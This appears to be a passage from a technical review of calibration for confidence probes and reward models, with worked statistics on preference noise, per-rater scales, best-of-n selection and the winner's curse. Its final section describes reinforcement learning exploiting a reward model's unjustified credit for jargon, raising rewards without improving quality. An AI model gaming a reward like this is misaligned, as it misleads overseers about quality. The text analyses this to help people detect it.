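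After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration. But each test used only about 100 statements, and with so few cases in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.08 to 0.10 by chance. Much of the remaining 0.135 may therefore be noise, and it is unclear whether the corrected probes would meet the limit. The small sample probably also explains why isotonic regression did worse, since it has to estimate many more values than Platt scaling does.

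Recalibration can't add information that a probe lacks. When Mishra and colleagues applied the same probes to questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, the c-statistic fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order of the scores, so it would leave those figures unchanged. At best it would pull nearly all the predictions towards 50%, making them well calibrated but not very useful.

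### Probes on language-model judges

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, got much better calibration without a separate correction. Their probes predict whether a judge, a language model that compares two responses, will pick the right one. They trained the probes to minimise the Brier score on data from a collection of almost 23,000 comparisons, then tested them on new comparisons from the same collection and on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table compares the ECE of the probes with that of the judges' verbalised confidence.

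| Test | Llama 8B: probe | Llama 8B: stated | Llama 70B: probe | Llama 70B: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, factual correctness | 0.075 | 0.174 | 0.025 | 0.131 |
| Same collection, human preference | 0.093 | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.121 |
| JudgeBench | 0.119 | 0.188 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| RewardBench | 0.145 | 0.038 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

These probes plausibly started out so much better calibrated than the medical ones because their training set was larger, though the tasks also differ. The Brier score is a less likely reason, because the logistic loss that Mishra and colleagues used also rewards accurate probabilities. With enough data, either should give a slope near one on similar cases.

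On RewardBench, the probes did worse than the judges' own stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are more accurate on this easier benchmark, so their stated confidence, which is usually too high, happens to be about right. For example, the stated confidence of another of their judges, a version of Llama 8B trained for judging, had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench. A judge that always claimed to be 90% sure would show the same pattern, because its ECE would be excellent on any benchmark where it was right 90% of the time.

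Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as "conservative" on RewardBench, and suggest that this could be an advantage where mistaken confidence is harmful. But a conservative probe's predictions may be too low on average, because it learned from harder comparisons, or too close together. They also found that the probe gave high confidence to fewer verdicts than the judge did, but that those verdicts were more often right, which is consistent with either fault. Their main measure, the Kuiper statistic, can't distinguish the two faults either, because it is the range of a running total of weighted errors and so discards the direction of the errors.

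A logistic regression on the RewardBench results would separate the two faults. The first appears in the intercept when the slope is fixed at one, and the second appears in the slope. A user could correct the average by raising every prediction's log-odds by the same amount, and a modest number of graded verdicts would be enough to estimate that amount. Estimating the slope takes more data, especially on an easy benchmark where the judge makes few mistakes.

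Kale compared probes with stated confidence in five open models. Before the models answered, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.18 on factual questions and 0.20 on logic puzzles, but only by 0.01 on mathematics. For these tests, Kale selected questions so that right and wrong answers each made up at most 65% of the total. A probe trained on such a mixture will underestimate the chance of a right answer if a model gets 90% of its users' questions right, even if the probe's slope is one.

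Kale also trained a probe that reads activations before the answer to imitate the confidence of a probe that reads them after the answer. This recovered much of the improvement in calibration from waiting for the answer. But if the later probe's predictions are over-dispersed, the earlier probe will learn some of that over-dispersion.

Miao and Ungar used their recalibrated probe to adjust the confidence that models express in words. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. They measured accuracy over 50 answers per question, so little of the remaining error comes from sampling noise. Qwen's remaining ECE of 0.107 could mean the adjusted confidence was too extreme, too cautious or off by a constant.

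## Reward models: rater scales, noisy preferences and picking the best candidate

A probe can give a probability, but a reward model gives each response a score without fixed units, such as 3.1 or −0.4. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. To check whether the scores are too spread out, a researcher must know what a one-point difference means.

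### The Bradley–Terry scale

The usual answer comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other:

log(chance of preferring A / chance of preferring B) = reward of A − reward of B

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1.1 gives the response with the higher reward odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 9 to 1, or 90%. Training a reward model is therefore "logistic regression on reward differences" (from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

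Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a system that needs a probability, for example to block unsafe responses, has to convert the rewards in a separate calibration step.

Doubling every reward changes the predictions. A difference of 2.2 becomes 4.4, and the predicted preference rises from 90% to almost 99%. A researcher can therefore check the scale with a logistic regression of people's choices in new comparisons on the reward differences. A slope below one means that the rewards are too spread out. The intercept should be zero if the order of the two responses is random. If the order is not random, a nonzero intercept may mean that annotators favour whichever response appears first.

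Most studies instead report pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the response the annotator chose has the higher reward. Like the c-statistic, it depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling them all doesn't change it.

The right scale for a reward model depends on whose choices it predicts. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates the rewards from a "temperature", which measures how random people's choices are, and notes that multiplying both by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Suppose careful annotators have log-odds 1.5 times those of hurried ones. A reward model with a slope of 1 for the hurried annotators then has a slope of 1.5 for the careful ones, although its ranking is equally good for both groups.

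If people are more consistent on some pairs than on others, the fitted rewards can rank candidates in the wrong order. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people slightly prefer A to both B and C, but prefer B to C much more consistently. If the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, and each pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B's strong result against C raises its reward above A's, although people prefer A when they compare the two directly, and rescaling the rewards can't correct this error.

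### Flipped preference labels

Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose that they click the wrong response 10% of the time, whichever one they prefer. The formula for misclassified outcomes then gives

recorded preference = 0.1 + 0.8 × true preference

| True preference | Recorded preference | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds | Recorded / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
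| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.46 |

A reward model that matches the true preferences exactly will look over-dispersed on these labels, with a logistic slope of 0.8 or less. The slope will be lower if the validation set contains many clear-cut comparisons, because flipped labels compress large differences most.

The flips also mean that the recorded preferences no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 9 to 1 each, the model implies odds of 81 to 1 for A over C. After the flips, the recorded preferences are 82% for A over B, 82% for B over C and 89% for A over C. No set of rewards fits all three, because rewards that fit the first two would put A and C about 3.0 apart, which implies 95% for A over C.

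Mistakes in the recorded choices also lower pair accuracy. If 10% of those choices are mistakes, a reward model that agrees with 80% of the choices people would make without mistakes agrees with only 74% of the recorded ones. Even a model that always agreed with the mistake-free choices would score 90%.

Whether the rewards should match the recorded or the error-free preferences depends on their use. To forecast the next batch of annotations, they should match the recorded preferences, mistakes included. A developer who trains a language model on the rewards has no reason to reproduce misclicks, so for that purpose a slope of one on the recorded labels means that the rewards are too close together. If the flip rate is known, the developer can use the formula above in training so that the rewards match the error-free preferences.

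### When disagreement is information

A minority vote may be a mistake or a real preference. Suppose 70% of annotators' choices favour A over B. Perhaps everyone prefers A and clicks B by mistake 30% of the time, or perhaps 30% of people prefer B. Two different annotators agree 58% of the time in either case, so agreement between annotators can't distinguish mistakes from real preferences, but asking the same annotator twice can. The two answers agree 58% of the time if the minority votes are mistakes, and always if they reflect stable preferences.

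The distinction also determines how minority votes affect the slope. If the true outcome is the share of people who prefer A, minority votes are independent noise, like single answers from a language model. If everyone really has the same preference, they are misclassifications and lower the slope.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement among annotators as information. It replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward functions, each representing one consistent point of view. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that rank A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

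A set of reward functions can represent preference patterns that a single one can't. For example, a third of people might rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Three reward functions, one for each group, match all the shares exactly.

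Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for a given average squared error grows at most in proportion to 1 divided by that error, and does not depend on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one by adding reward functions one at a time, each trained on the errors that remain. The set may not correspond to real groups of people. If half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits 50–50, but any other ranking and its reverse would give the same split.

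In their experiments, these sets of reward functions had a lower squared error than the best possible single function. The comparison favours the sets because it counts only which response a function ranks higher, so a single function can predict only 0% or 100% for a pair that splits raters 70–30. A Bradley–Terry model could predict 70%. But a language model trained to maximise even a perfectly calibrated Bradley–Terry reward may learn to give the response the majority prefers every time.

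### A separate line for each rater

Some datasets contain ratings instead of comparisons, and people use rating scales differently. One person may give a mediocre response 80 out of 100, while another never goes above 70. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate line for each rater:

rating = rater's offset + rater's slope × reward + noise

This is the usual regression of outcomes on predictions, but the slope need not be one, because rewards and ratings have different units. Raj tested the method on PRISM, a collection of 0-to-100 ratings by people in 75 countries, using the 1,394 raters who had given at least six.

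With so few ratings, some of the fitted lines will be badly wrong, so PEBS shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

On PRISM, the offsets had a variance of about 116 across raters, and the ratings scattered around the common line with a standard deviation of 23.5. An offset estimated from six ratings therefore has a sampling variance of about 23.5²/6, or 92, and gets a weight of 0.56. With 50 ratings, the weight is 0.91.

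| Method | Typical error on new ratings (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward without calibration | 27.13 |
| One common line | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the common line, but pair accuracy was 0.6834 for both, so checking only pair accuracy would miss the improvement. The accuracy was the same because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses for the same rater. One rater had a slightly negative slope, but this did not affect the measured accuracy.

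Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. Adjusting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards to remove their information, because knowing that a rater is generous helps predict their ratings for any response. Only the slopes depend on the reward model. On a set of harm ratings, however, either adjustment alone made the predictions worse, but both together reduced the error by 9.7%.

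A rater's slope can be low because they use a narrow part of the scale or because they value different things from the reward model. The slope equals the correlation times SD(rating)/SD(reward), so a weak correlation lowers it even for someone who uses the whole scale. Raj found that on PRISM the slopes differed mainly because of raters' values rather than noise in their ratings. No straight line can correct a difference in values, because that would require changing the order of the responses.

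The gain fell to 5.9% when Raj predicted ratings in conversations that were not used to fit the lines. With only three ratings per rater, shrinkage did worse than the common line, and Raj recommends waiting until there are at least five. Shrinkage also increased the error for 28% of raters. It moves raters with few ratings furthest towards the average, which could hurt members of under-represented groups with unusual but real preferences.

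PEBS failed badly with some base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. This test used five qualities that annotators had scored, such as coherence and verbosity, as the "raters" in place of people. When Raj trained the reward models on coherence scores, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi reward models each gave nearly the same prediction for every response. A slope has Var(p) in its denominator, so it is very imprecise when predictions hardly vary, which may explain the failures. When Raj trained the same base models on verbosity instead, PEBS cut the error on coherence by more than 40% for all of them. The results don't show that PEBS would fail for human raters with Llama or Yi. On PRISM and the harm ratings, it helped with all three reward models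 that Raj tried, including one based on a smaller Llama.

### Errors that an overall figure hides

A reward model can have a good overall slope and accuracy but still give too much credit for a particular feature. Suppose its rewards are right except that it adds one point for technical jargon, and that in 10% of comparisons only one of the responses contains jargon. If the true log-odds have a variance of 2, the unjustified points add 0.1 to the variance of the reward differences, and the logistic slope is roughly 2/2.1, or 0.95, which is close to the ideal of 1. But when two responses are equally good and only one contains jargon, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the one with jargon, instead of 50%.

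In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in four reward models. They had a language model rewrite responses to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for list formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this rate "miscalibration", but it measures wrong rankings, and rescaling the rewards would not change it. Some of the disagreement may also be due to noise in the human judgments, since each majority comes from only three votes.

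The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's choices. In the training data, when only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have amplified weak patterns like these, which partly explains the difference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had too much of a feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 for flattery and list formatting. The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of pair accuracy, hardly moved, so it did not show the original errors or these changes.

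Errors can also depend on which language model wrote a response. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers. Average rewards correlated strongly and positively with the Arena's ratings, but the reward models scored some language models too highly, such as a version of Gemma 2. CHARM adds a constant to an overvalued model's rewards so that its average predicted win rate matches the human one, then uses the adjusted comparisons for further training. This raised accuracy on another benchmark by 0.74 points on average.

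Adding a constant to a model's rewards is the right correction only if the reward scale is right. If all the rewards are twice as far apart as they should be, a model that really is better will also have too high a predicted win rate. Lowering its rewards by a constant would then fix the average but leave the individual differences too large. A logistic slope fitted to direct human comparisons would show which problem is present.

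Developers can correct rewards for a measurable feature, such as length, without more training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average reward at each length with a smooth curve and subtracts it. Across 33 reward models, the RewardBench score rose by 3.11 points on average, although one model lost 1.02. The method assumes that length is unrelated to quality, so it removes deserved credit wherever longer answers are better.

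### Choosing the best of 16

People often use a reward model to choose the best of several responses. In the running example, the true outcome has a variance of 1 and the calibrated predictions have a standard deviation of 0.6. If someone generates 16 candidates and the predictions are normally distributed, the highest prediction is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking that candidate gives an average predicted gain of 1.77 × 0.6 = 1.06 over a random candidate. Because the predictions are calibrated, the actual gain is also 1.06 on average.

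Doubling the predictions leaves the same candidate on top. The predicted gain becomes 2.12, but the actual gain is still 1.06. In general,

predicted gain = 1.77 × SD(p)

actual gain = 1.77 × correlation × SD(t)

and the actual gain divided by the predicted gain is the slope. The next table also includes the noisy predictor from the discussion of measurement errors, whose predictions contain random noise with a variance of 0.09.

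| Predictor | Slope | Correlation | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Doubled | 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Halved | 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| With random noise | 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The correlation determines how much better the chosen candidate is, and the slope determines whether its predicted score is unbiased. A developer who only wants to pick the best response can therefore ignore the slope, unless they also report how much the responses have improved.

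*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws a similar distinction for experiments that compare several treatments, separating the overestimate of the chosen treatment's value from regret, which is how much worse that treatment is than the best one. With the doubled predictor, the overestimate is 2.12 − 1.06 = 1.06 and the regret is 1.77 − 1.06 = 0.71. Halving the predictions removes the overestimate but leaves the regret at 0.71. In the paper's simulations, using all the data to pick the winner gave the lowest regret. When the treatments were similar, using one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value gave the least biased estimates.

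### When the scale changes the choice

The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which response has the highest reward, but developers often combine rewards with other quantities.

**Penalties.** When developers train a language model on rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under a common form of this penalty, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and λ is 1, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. Doubling the rewards makes it 7.4 times as likely, the same effect as halving λ. In a training experiment by Raj, results collapsed with uncorrected rewards once the model had moved far enough from the original, but held up with rewards corrected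 by PEBS.

**Thresholds.** Suppose replacing a default answer is worthwhile only if the improvement is at least 1.5. With 16 candidates, the calibrated predictor predicts an average improvement of 1.06, so the default will usually stay. The doubled predictor predicts 2.12, which will usually lead to a replacement that isn't worthwhile.

When a developer adds a reward for helpfulness to one for safety, the scale of each reward affects which answer ranks higher. If answer A is 1.0 better than B on helpfulness and 1.5 worse on safety, B's total is 0.5 higher. Doubling the helpfulness rewards makes A's total 0.5 higher. Scale also matters when a developer averages several reward models, because the one with the widest spread of scores has the most influence.

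### Choosing by a noisy score

Independent noise in the outcome does not change the slope when the outcome is used only to check predictions. But when someone uses the measured outcome to choose a candidate, the measurement acts as a prediction, and noise in a prediction lowers the slope. In the running example, the noisy measurements have a standard deviation of 1.41 and a reliability of 0.5, so the candidate with the highest of 16 measurements appears to be 2.50 above average but is really only 1.25 above it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and others call it the winner's curse.

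In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions of its instructions, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 other questions that the model did not use to choose a version.

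With 16 selection questions, the best version's real lead over the average proposal was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. This percentage is in effect the slope from regressing real differences on measured ones. By the end of a run in the main study, the score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the other 600 questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

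Testing whether a change helps before accepting it doesn't remove the bias, particularly when most changes are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were improvements. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, it appears to raise accuracy by 2.6 points on average.

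GEPA, an existing tool for improving instructions, showed the same problem. With 16 validation questions, its own scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task about bank customers' requests, they implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

Noise can also make the choices worse, because it lowers the correlation as well as the slope. On the question-sorting task, using 256 questions instead of 16 raised the real gain of the smallest model's own loop from 13.7 to 24.2 points. Using more questions made no clear difference on school mathematics, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve complete runs.

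To report progress, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and the current instructions on questions that the loop has never used. With 64 such questions, this audit removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to detect small improvements, and detecting them would take a few hundred questions.

### Accurate models that mislead an optimiser

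Fresh data solve the problem when the errors are random. They may not help when the model itself is wrong in the cases that an optimiser chooses. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with a single decision, such as a dose between 0 and 1. With convenient numbers, the benefit rises steadily from 0 to 10 as the dose increases to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data on evenly spread doses fits a straight line through zero and gets

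predicted benefit = 9.95 × dose

Over all doses, regressing the benefits on the predictions gives a slope of about 0.98 and a correlation of 0.98, with a typical error of 0.58. But someone who uses the line to choose a dose will pick a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 9.95 and the actual benefit is zero. More data would not prevent this mistake, because it would produce the same line.

This model, which Bastani and colleagues describe as well calibrated, is calibrated on average. But the highest 1% of its predictions are far too high, so it fails the stricter condition that outcomes match predictions at every level. A calibration curve would show the error if the validation set had enough cases in that range, but a set of 100 cases would have about one.

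Their other example doesn't depend on the highest predictions. Refugees can go to one of two cities, and their chances of finding work depend only on their own characteristics. A score x summarises these characteristics, and the true outcome is x in both cities. In the past, 99% of refugees went to the same city. Because of its penalty, ridge regression fitted to this data predicts x for the common city but only x/2 for the rare one. The slope is 2 in the rare city, but so few people went there that the overall slope for past refugees is 1.00.

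An optimiser that uses these predictions will send everyone with a negative x to the rare city. Someone with x = −1 has a predicted outcome of −0.5 there and −1 in the common city. If x is normally distributed with a variance of 1, the predicted average gain is 0.20, and the actual gain is zero. Checking the plan with a second model, trained on different refugees, doesn't reveal the error, because the same penalty produces it in both models.

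Bastani and colleagues also built a realistic simulation with 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees, in which no assignment could change the expected employment rate. The models still predicted gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% reported in published studies of refugee matching. The published gains may be real, but the method would have produced large estimates even if they were not. An unbiased alternative uses only refugees who happened to go to the location that the plan recommends, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to go there. With 43 locations, few refugees met that condition, so the estimates were too noisy to be useful.

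### Why the slope may not survive optimisation

In the best-of-16 example, the predicted gain was right because the candidates came from the same population as the validation cases and the calibration curve was straight. With more candidates, the curve must stay straight further from the mean. The highest prediction among 1,000 candidates averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A validation set of 500 cases will usually contain none that high, so the predicted gain relies on extending the line beyond the data.

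Training a language model on the rewards also breaks the first condition, because the model then writes responses that were rare or absent before. The reward model that gives an unjustified point for jargon has a slope of about 0.95 on ordinary comparisons, where jargon seldom makes a difference. If training teaches the language model to put jargon in every response, rewards rise by one point but quality doesn't change, so the slope for that change is zero. Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors because exploiting them can be easier than writing better responses.

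A researcher should therefore check the slope again on the responses that the optimisation produced, for example by having people compare a random sample of them with the original model's answers to the same prompts. Suppose the new responses' rewards are about 2.2 higher, so the reward model predicts that people will choose them 90% of the time, but people choose them only 60% of the time. The actual log-odds are then 0.41, less than a fifth of the predicted 2.2. With 100 comparisons, the 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect this gap. Another reward model trained on similar data would be a poor substitute for the human judges, because it might reward the same jargon.
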